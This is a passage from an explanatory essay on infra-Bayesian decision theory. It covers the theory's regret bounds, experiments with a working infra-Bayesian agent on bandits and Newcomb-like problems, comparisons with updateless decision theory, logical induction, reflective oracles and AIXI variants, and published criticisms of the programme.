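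The assumption can still fail. Suppose A delivers with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3, which contradicts both relay hypotheses. The agent abandons A after a couple of hundred messages and then permanently uses B, the worse relay. An opponent who respects the limits for a year and then finds a way around them causes a similar failure.

The bounds also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit, the adversary has the same choices in every round under the true hypothesis, whatever the agent did before. Kosoy left environments with a lasting state to future work, and in the episodic tasks that Appel and Kosoy study, the state resets at the start of every episode. Suppose instead that the opponent controls one of the two relays and will permanently shut down the network once a message is sent through it. If the agent can't tell which relay that is, then however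 it chooses where to send its first message, it has at least an even chance of causing the shutdown under one of the two possibilities. An agent that never sends a message earns nothing. Every learner's regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

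## Testing a working agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and ran it in four small experiments. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state, so every round offers the same choices whatever happened before.

### What the program stores

The program stores its set as a finite list of extreme points, each with its scale and offset, and updates that list after every observation.

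A designer builds the list by combining simpler beliefs in two ways. A classical mixture gives each belief a weight, as a prior does. A Knightian mixture includes the beliefs without weights, and the agent evaluates each option under the belief that is worst for that option. A designer can nest the two, for example by weighting several reward rates within a "safe" model and within a "risky" one, then combining the two models without weights.

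In a bandit, the program stores only how often it has pulled each arm and how often that arm gave a reward. These counts are enough to update the weights, because the order of the rewards doesn't matter.

Before acting, the program calculates the lowest value of each policy on a fixed list, which can include random policies, and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest.

### Matching an ordinary Bayesian

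In the first experiment, Aryal and colleagues checked the software by comparing the agent with an ordinary Bayesian agent. They gave the agent a single extreme point, with the same uniform prior over reward rates as the Bayesian agent, and ran both on four two-armed bandits with the same random seeds. With only one extreme point, there is nothing to minimize over and the update reduces to conditioning, so any difference would have been a bug. The two agents' choices and regret matched exactly.

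### Two arms with unknown odds

In the second experiment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly an adversary, chooses both probabilities anew each round. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, reached when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2.

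Each Bayesian agent in this experiment was certain of one corner of the allowed range. An agent certain that the arms' reward probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1, and its expected regret is 0.5 a round if they are really 0.3 and 0.8. The other three corners all favour arm 2, as does a uniform prior over the whole range, under which the arms' average rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. Aryal and colleagues conclude that the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret, but acknowledge that a uniform prior leads to the same choice. They argue, correctly, that a Bayesian has to add an assumption that the intervals don't supply, though most of the obvious assumptions would also have led to arm 2 here.

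Maximin doesn't minimise regret either. Suppose an agent pulls arm 1 with probability q. Its regret is at most 0.5q when arm 2 is better and at most 0.3(1 − q) when arm 1 is better. These two bounds are equal when q is 3/8, which limits regret to about 0.19 a round. The agent's guaranteed reward is then about 0.36, slightly below maximin's 0.4. If regret is the score, the comparison should include an agent that minimises its maximum regret, since that agent would have won.

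The infra-Bayesian agent never switches to arm 1, however well that arm does. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent chose it. The agent behaves this way because the hypotheses they gave it allow any pair of probabilities within the intervals in every round, whatever happened earlier, so no record of past rewards can rule out a drop to 0.3 in the next round.

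Suppose the designer suspects that arm 1 always pays with probability 0.6 or more. Adding this hypothesis in a Knightian mixture doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the original set already contains every distribution that fits it. In a classical mixture with weight w on the new hypothesis, the lowest value of arm 1 in the first round is 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w), so the agent tries it if w exceeds one third. The optimistic learners of the previous section would treat the suspicion as a separate hypothesis, start with arm 1, and stay with it as long as it paid about 0.6. To get the agent to exploit a good arm, the designer therefore has to supply a hypothesis that connects past rewards to future ones, and combine it with the others so that it can affect the choice.

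The decision rule also affects whether an agent learns from evidence. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies an agent that sees signals about a yes-or-no question, each correct with the same unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. The authors reject maximin because the worst case is a useless signal, so the agent would ignore its data. After one signal, an agent that minimises its maximum regret moves its belief from 1/2 to 3/4, halfway between the right beliefs for a useless signal and a perfect one. If the signals are even slightly informative, this agent eventually learns the answer, but its error after n signals shrinks only roughly as e^(−C√n), for some constant C. The error of an agent that knows the signals' quality shrinks exponentially in n. To square a small error, the informed agent needs about twice as many signals, while the regret-minimising agent needs about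 four times as many.

### Newcomb's problem with small prizes

The third experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and a possible $10 in the closed one. The agent takes the closed box alone ("one-boxes") with probability p. The predictor reads p and has accuracy α, so it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The closed box is worth $10 times the probability that it is full, and the visible box adds $1 whenever the agent takes both. The expected reward is therefore 10(1 − α) + 1 + p(20α − 11), where α is the predictor's accuracy and p is the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. The reward rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls with p if α is below it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from taking both boxes to taking only the closed one at this point,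 as it should. It also found the best policies in two related games, Asymmetric Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy led to a single distribution, so the maximin rule reduced to maximizing the expected prize. The experiment confirms that the program can represent an environment that depends on the agent's policy, but it can't confirm their claim that the agent one-boxes "for the correct reason". An evidential decision theorist compares 10α with 10(1 − α) + 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy, and switches to one-boxing at the same accuracy as the agent.

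Telling the agent only that α lies between 0.5 and 1 would have tested the set as well. Always one-boxing then guarantees $5, and always taking both boxes guarantees $1. One-boxing half the time earns $5.50 at every accuracy, which is the best guarantee available. A program with that policy on its list should find it.

Learning is the harder part. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell et al., 2021) gives a result about agents that learn a value for each action, and it applies to this game. Taking both boxes always adds $1 once the prediction is fixed, so if such an agent settles on an action, it will be taking both, which earns $1 instead of $10 against a perfect predictor. But an ordinary bandit algorithm that treats whole policies as its arms could learn to one-box from the rewards alone, so tests of an infra-Bayesian learner should also compare it with that algorithm.

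### An arm that can cause a catastrophe

The fourth experiment is the most informative, because the agent has something to learn and caution can reduce its reward. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world these are the only rewards, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm also sometimes loses the agent 1,000.

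The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. Some are "greedy" and always take the action with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true. The benchmark for regret is the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

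| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
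| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The regret figures measure expected losses and are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a one per cent chance of catastrophe. Each such pull then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. So the median infra-Bayesian run in mostly risky worlds included a single pull of the trapped arm, while the median run of the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior included more than 60. In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm had the higher reward and used that knowledge to avoid it. Its regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100, since each such pull adds 0.4.

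If a Bayesian gives probability w to a risky world, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10w, so the agent avoids it once w exceeds 0.04. A Bayesian who began with even odds on the two kinds of world would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The prior of 0.01 fails because it is below 0.04 and experience can't correct it in time. In a risky world, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 pulls of the trapped arm cause no catastrophe, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The agent with the wrong prior usually learns that the world is risky only when the catastrophe happens.

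In the mostly safe worlds, caution adds about 0.4 to regret each round. In a risky world, a bold agent that keeps pulling the higher-reward arm until its first catastrophe pulls it about 63 times on average, for a mean regret of about 609. On these figures, caution gives lower regret on average if more than about six per cent of worlds are risky. A designer who knows that the share is well above or below six per cent can choose without a set of priors. The set is useful to a designer who doesn't know the share and would rather accept a regret of 40 in a safe world than risk 609 in a risky one.

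### A stronger Bayesian rival

A comparison by economists and philosophers is less favourable to sets of priors. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each of 1,000 games, an agent sees four new tosses and may then bet on the next one, at odds that vary randomly between games. All agents face the same tosses and odds. The simulations use coins whose probability of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The Bayesian agent, called Stan, starts with a uniform prior over the bias. The other agents start with a set of priors that ranges from strongly favouring heads to strongly favouring tails.

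No agent with a set of priors did better than Stan overall. Some matched Stan when the bias was moderate, but each did worse than Stan for at least one bias. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, summarises an earlier study of nine decision rules for sets of priors. Cautious agents in that study could still lose money overall, because those that declined early bets had no winnings to offset their later mistakes.

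Suppose a coin has landed heads in eight of nine tosses, and a bet on heads costs 0.7 and pays 1. Stan's probability for heads is 9/11, or 0.82, so the bet is worth about 0.12 and Stan takes it. The set-based agents' interval for heads runs from 0.08 to 0.98. They would bet on tails under the Hurwicz rule that did best for sets in these studies, which puts a weight of only one quarter on the worst case. A maximin agent would not bet on either side.

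The width of the set explains much of this. Each of its extreme priors acts like 100 imaginary tosses, 99 of them on one side. If 90 per cent of tosses land heads, a maximin agent with this set needs about 345 tosses before it will pay 0.7 for the bet on heads. With Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model and s = 2, it needs about seven. Peden and colleagues accept that a narrower set would do better, but object that it would represent the agent's initial ignorance less faithfully. That objection matters for a theory of belief, but much less for a designer who wants a high reward. The coin also has a fixed bias and no opponent sets the odds, so the simulation measures how much reward caution loses when there is nothing to guard against.

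### Checks for a fairer test

The infra-Bayesian experiments would be better if they adopted the coin study's shared tosses, sensible prior and range of biases. Several other checks would also help.

1. Include a Bayesian with a worst-case prior. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, compute approximately least favourable priors for several learning problems, and find that the resulting policies are more robust than those based on a uniform prior. This comparison would separate the benefit of holding a set from the benefit of preparing for the worst.
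2. Vary the truth while holding each agent's prior fixed. The trap experiment has no Bayesian who expects danger in mostly safe worlds. A fixed policy's mean regret changes in a straight line with the share of risky worlds, so running every agent in all-safe and all-risky worlds would give the mean for every share in between. Medians don't have this property.
3. Report both reward and regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues use regret because an unrestricted adversary could simply set every reward to zero, but maximin agents aim at guaranteed reward and should also get credit for it.
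4. Use an opponent that watches the agent and responds, and compare the agent with standard algorithms for adversarial bandits.
5. Put the truth outside the agent's set. Aryal and colleagues motivate their agent by the danger of a wrong model, yet in all four experiments only the Bayesians had one. If arm 2 in the second experiment paid at 0.2 and arm 1 at 0.6, the infra-Bayesian agent would go on pulling arm 2 and lose 0.4 a round.
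6. Add predictor problems in which a wrong prediction can go unnoticed. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* already formalises transparent and noisy versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging for agents that meet them repeatedly.

Testing how agents handle an irreversible catastrophe, such as the permanent shutdown of the relay network, would require better theory as well as a better experiment. In the trap bandit, play continues after a loss of 1,000, and the agent can use what it has learned. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when a mistake may be permanent. A test could still record how often each agent made the fatal move, but nobody has yet established what score a good agent should get.

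## Comparing sets of priors with other theories of agents

The experiments compared infra-Bayesian agents with agents that hold a single prior, but several other theories also deal with an agent whose world contains other agents as complex as itself. A small game shows how these theories differ. Each night an agent guards gate A or gate B, and an attacker that is as capable as the agent and models it attacks one of them. The agent earns 1 if it guards the attacked gate and 0 otherwise, and the attacker wants it to earn 0.

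An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin out of the attacker's sight earns 1/2 a night on average, whatever the attacker does. It can't guarantee more, because the attacker can toss a coin too. An ordinary Bayesian can do much worse. Suppose its hypotheses are all the patterns of attacks that some class of simple programs could produce, and it guards the gate it thinks is more likely to be attacked. The attacker runs a copy of the agent's program and attacks the other gate, so the agent never earns anything. None of its hypotheses describes this attacker, because predicting the attacker requires running the agent itself. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy called this kind of failure the result of a dogmatic belief. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all easy to compute is wrongly certain that the world is easy to compute.

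### What infra-Bayesianism adds to credal sets

Peter Walley's theory and infra-Bayesianism both use closed, convex sets of distributions and lower expectations. The resemblance is partly a coincidence. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) reports that Kosoy and Appel heard of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own.

Kosoy and Appel's main addition is a prior over credal sets. Each set is a hypothesis that works like a law limiting what the adversary can do, and the agent can learn which laws hold, much as a Bayesian learns which distribution is true. The elements of a set also include scales and offsets, which let the agent update without abandoning its plan. The adversary can respond to the agent's whole policy. Aryal and colleagues contrast this with robust Markov decision processes, the usual engineering approach to worst-case planning, where the environment normally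 doesn't depend on the policy. As adamShimi points out, earlier work on imprecise probability gave guarantees about predictions, while Kosoy and Appel wanted guarantees about reward.

In the gates example, an agent that can hide its coin is guaranteed a value of 1/2 a night even if the attacker can do anything. Suppose the agent also considers the law that the attacker never attacks gate A on a Sunday. If this law is true, the agent can guard B on Sundays and toss a coin on the other six nights, which raises its guarantee from 3.5 to 4 a week. The agent doesn't need a model of how the attacker thinks, and the guarantee holds against every attacker that obeys the law, however capable. If the attacker can see the coin, the guarantee falls to 1 a week.

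### Updateless and functional decision theory

An updateless agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under its original prior, and follows it whatever it later observes. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats an agent's choice as the output of a function. An accurate predictor computes the same function, so the agent picks the output that leads to the best result if every computation of the function returns it. Kosoy treats the two as roughly the same theory. Both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying in counterfactual mugging.

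It is hard to state what would happen if the function had a different output. If a program takes both boxes, the supposition that it takes one box is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from it. Kosoy said in the AXRP interview that nobody had fully formalised updateless decision theory before infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the impossible supposition by letting the adversary guess any policy and deleting the histories that contradict the guess.

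The two approaches can still disagree, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, which adamShimi uses to explain why an agent should keep to its plan. A driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and will take it to the city only if the driver predicts that it will pay on arrival. An updateless agent pays, so it gets the lift. But if the driver never errs, the problem isn't pseudocausal, because an agent left in the desert can't show that a prediction was false. An infra-Bayesian agent then has no reason to prefer the better policy, as in the full-box version of transparent Newcomb.

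An updateless agent that is sure the attacker will predict its policy but not its coin flip guards a gate chosen at random and earns 1/2. If it isn't sure, it needs a probability for each way the attacker might respond to each policy. When the opponent is as complex as the agent, that distribution is as hard to write down as the one an ordinary Bayesian needs. Updateless decision theory improves how an agent chooses given its beliefs, but doesn't explain where good beliefs about such an opponent would come from.

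### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 for agents that are uncertain about mathematical facts because they haven't had time to compute them. A program runs an imaginary market in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are efficient programs, and more of them enter the market as time passes. Each day the program looks for prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out, and it uses these prices as probabilities. For example, a share in the statement that a distant digit of π is 7 should cost about 0.1 until the program can work out the digit.

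Logical induction guarantees that no efficient trader can make an unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. As adamShimi explains, this doesn't depend on any assumption about the true distribution, so it holds even if every hypothesis the agent could write down is false. But the guarantee is about prices, and logical induction has no decision rule of its own.

This matters a lot in the game at the gates. Suppose the attacker computes each night's price for the statement "the attack will be at A" and attacks A exactly when the price is below 1/2. A price of 0.6 is then too high, because the attack comes at B, and a price of 0.4 is too low, because the attack comes at A. Traders exploit both errors, so the price moves extremely close to 1/2. An agent that guards whichever gate has the higher price still earns nothing on any night, although no efficient trader can exploit its prices.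 (A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 1/2 could profit, but the rules require trades to change continuously with the price.) If the agent instead guards A with a probability equal to the price, and hides its coin flip from the attacker, it earns about 1/2.

Kosoy joined this line of work to sets of distributions before developing infra-Bayesianism. In Kosoy's earlier paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, as adamShimi describes it, the forecaster's hypotheses are convex sets, and its forecasts come to agree with any hypothesis that is true. The market in Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm comes from the same line of work. Their announcement, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), describes the algorithm as forming beliefs in a way similar to Garrabrant's and then acting on them. The algorithm supplies the decision rule that logical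 induction lacks, but its result is weaker because it needs a true hypothesis in its class, even if only a partial one.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Game theorists call the Bayesian's trouble at the gates the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose priors are over that class.

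*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small class of strategies that contains a best reply to any mixture of its members. The strategies are for a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy starts by cooperating and switches permanently to defecting at a fixed round, if it has one, or after the other player defects, whichever comes first. For example, a player who is almost sure that the other will defect in round 50 should defect in round 49, and the class includes a strategy that does so. This class suits only one game, and larger classes usually lack this property because a best reply takes more computation than the strategies it replies to.

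A reflective oracle removes this obstacle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. A player gives it a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program will produce a certain output with probability above p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

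The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program asks whether it will output "left" with a probability above 1/2, then outputs "right" if the answer is yes and "left" if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs "left" with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's rules. A player can estimate any such probability to any precision, without running the program, by asking about different values of p and halving the range each time.

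Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies computable with such an oracle include every computable strategy and the best replies to any reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, they converge when they use Thompson sampling. A 2016 version of this work covered unknown games but didn't correctly solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem for Bayesian players.

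At the gates, the agent and the attacker can each ask the oracle what the other will do. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with even odds, so the agent earns 1/2. The infra-Bayesian agent also earned 1/2, but without modelling the attacker, whereas here each side has an accurate model of the other. An accurate model helps more against a weaker opponent. If the attacker always attacks A, a Bayesian with the oracle learns this and earns almost 1 a night, while an infra-Bayesian agent benefits from the pattern only if one of its laws covers it.

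This result weakens one of the arguments for infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy told AXRP that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, because it could consult the model and do the opposite. But with a reflective oracle that may randomise, an agent can consistently know the probabilities of its own actions. Kosoy's other argument, that the agent is too big to fit among its own hypotheses, still applies to any machine with limited resources. The oracle in the theorem is limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close any one of them is. The players must also use the same oracle, and an attacker who uses a different one may fall outside the class.

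This framework fits predictors less well because a player's environment depends only on the player's moves, not on its strategy. In a single round of Newcomb's problem, the agent would therefore treat the contents of the closed box as fixed and take both boxes.

### Universal and pessimistic agents

Hutter's AIXI is an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every environment a program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. Its hypotheses include any computable attacker, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so they don't include an attacker that is also an AIXI agent.

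Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing output partway through a history, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as ignorance instead. The agent's beliefs then form a credal set whose members distribute the missing probability differently over possible continuations. Their measure of value, the Choquet integral, equals the lower expectation over this set.

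The two readings can lead to different choices. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter describe, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward has weight 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 from that step on, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. This adds 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the maximin agent takes action 2. If 0 were also a possible reward, the two readings would agree.

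The credal reading has a computational advantage. If rewards are never negative, a program can calculate a rising series of lower bounds that converges on a policy's value. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that another way of filling in the missing probability might be better. Their credal set also helps little at the gates, because it covers only what happens after a hypothesis stops making predictions, and a false hypothesis about the attacker can keep making confident predictions forever.

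Michael Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses worst cases for a different purpose. It has a single prior over models of the world, which it updates by conditioning. To choose a policy, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability passes a threshold, then finds the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human, and does so less and less often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

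These results address the problem that the infra-Bayesian learning theorems leave out. In the relay network, where one wrong message would shut the network down forever, a pessimistic agent can let the mentor send the first message and use a relay only after seeing that it is safe. But the proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, so they don't cover an attacker too complex for any of those models to describe. In an online exchange with Cohen, Kosoy called the two theories very different for this reason, while Cohen pointed out that their rules for choosing actions are similar. Kosoy agreed that someone might be able to merge the theories.

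| Theory | Beliefs | Choice | Guarantee | Newcomb's predictor | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | Prior over credal sets | Maximin over policies | Reward near the value of any true law, against anything that obeys it | Fits if the problem is pseudocausal | Efficient for some bandits |
| Updateless and functional decision theory | One prior, plus an account of what depends on the agent's program | Best expected policy | Best by the agent's own prior | Fits by design | No general algorithm |
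| Logical induction | Market prices | No rule of its own | No unlimited profit for efficient traders | Can be forecast, but gives no choice | Computable but very slow |
| Reflective oracles | Prior over strategies that use the oracle | Highest expected reward or Thompson sampling | Approximate equilibrium with players who share the oracle | A player whose strategy is fixed | Approximations with unknown error |
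| Cohen and Hutter's agent | One prior over models | Maximin over likely models, or ask the mentor | At least the mentor's reward, if the truth is among the models | Only if a model includes it | Impractical for large classes |
| Wyeth and Hutter's agent | Universal mixture as a credal set | Maximin | Best by the agent's own beliefs | No special treatment | Value has computable lower bounds |

### Criticisms of infra-Bayesianism

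David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent more than three months studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as mentor, published a mostly critical review in February 2023. Matolcsi thought that infra-Bayesianism handled Newcomb's problem well but had produced many definitions and few theorems showing that its agents do something valuable that AIXI can't. Matolcsi (2023), *A Very Non-Technical Explanation of the Basics of Infra-Bayesianism*, and a discussion below it restate this complaint as a distinction between internal and external results. Complex analysis, for example, became established in mathematics partly through external results about prime numbers, which had interested people long before the subject existed. Kosoy replied that whether a result is external depends on the original problem. If the problem is to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, a strong enough regret bound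 is an external result, because it would be evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence.

Matolcsi's criticism was fairer in 2023 than it is now. The proofs since then about bandits and episodic tasks concern problems that can be stated without infra-Bayesian terms, such as setting traffic lights when nobody can predict where drivers will go. These proofs are still far from the regret bounds that Kosoy had in mind.

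Matolcsi also worked out how well an agent with low regret is guaranteed to do when the truth is too complex for it. Suppose an agent must predict a sequence that has a 1 in every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square) and a 0 everywhere else. Its hypotheses include only machines with finitely many states, and none of these can produce the sequence for long. An ordinary learner can have low regret under every hypothesis and still have a fatal flaw, such as always guessing wrong when the digits so far match the square-free pattern. The flaw adds almost no regret under any hypothesis, because the digits soon stop matching the pattern.

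An infra-Bayesian agent can also consider the law that every fourth digit is 0 and the rest are arbitrary, which is true of the square-free sequence. A learner with low regret under this law must eventually get at least about a quarter of the digits right. Otherwise, an adversary bound only by the law could produce the square-free sequence and give the learner high regret. But the agent may never learn to predict every fourth digit. It could meet the requirement by guessing 1 every time, which is right for about 61 per cent of positions but wrong for every fourth one. Matolcsi found this only moderately satisfying. Kosoy answered that an agent's overall success matters more than which digits it gets right, and that a wrong guess at one digit might make others easier to predict.

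Matolcsi gives a more troubling example, in which an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns it, and then its luck improves for an unrelated reason. If its best law guarantees 0.5 a round and it now receives 0.8, it could touch the stove every round, losing 0.2 each time, and still have no regret. Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't do this unless some plausible hypothesis made touching the stove worthwhile, but acknowledged that the regret bound alone doesn't rule it out. Kosoy suggested looking for a stronger requirement that would, but the first attempts ran into difficulties.

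Matolcsi's strongest objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension in which an agent's values concern which computations the universe runs. The mathematics requires that no computation have a value below zero. An agent with this restriction would create a world of torment in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has positive value and the torment can't count against it. Kosoy regards this as a serious problem, but has suggested that in a finite universe the torment would at least take up room that could have gone to something better. Matolcsi wasn't reassured, and argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same restriction under one fairly natural assumption. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of writing on the subject, includes a 2025 proposal by Marcus Ogren for a version of infra-Bayesian physicalism without the restriction.

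In the review, Matolcsi also questions whether any theory of ideal agents will help people control real AI systems. Kosoy's research programme assumes that capable systems approximate some ideal, as a strong chess player approximates perfect play. Matolcsi expects the first dangerous systems to be collections of rough heuristics, and doubts that knowing whether Napoleon was closer to a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian would have helped British generals predict him. This objection would apply equally to the other theories in the table.

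A more basic doubt is whether an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are any more feasible to specify than a Bayesian's. Laws can leave parts of the world undescribed, but an agent might need laws so detailed to perform well that writing them down, or computing with them, would be as impossible as describing the whole world. Kosoy holds that an infra-Bayesian, unlike a Bayesian with limited computing power, has to assume only that the world has some simple, computationally tractable properties that an agent can exploit.

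That assumption is weaker, but a true law can be simple and still add little to the agent's score. The Sunday law takes one sentence to state and adds half a point a week. To earn much more against a capable attacker, the agent would need many such laws that the attacker could not break. So far, the evidence comes from problems in which researchers wrote the laws by hand, and nobody has shown that a machine in a realistic environment could find enough valuable ones.
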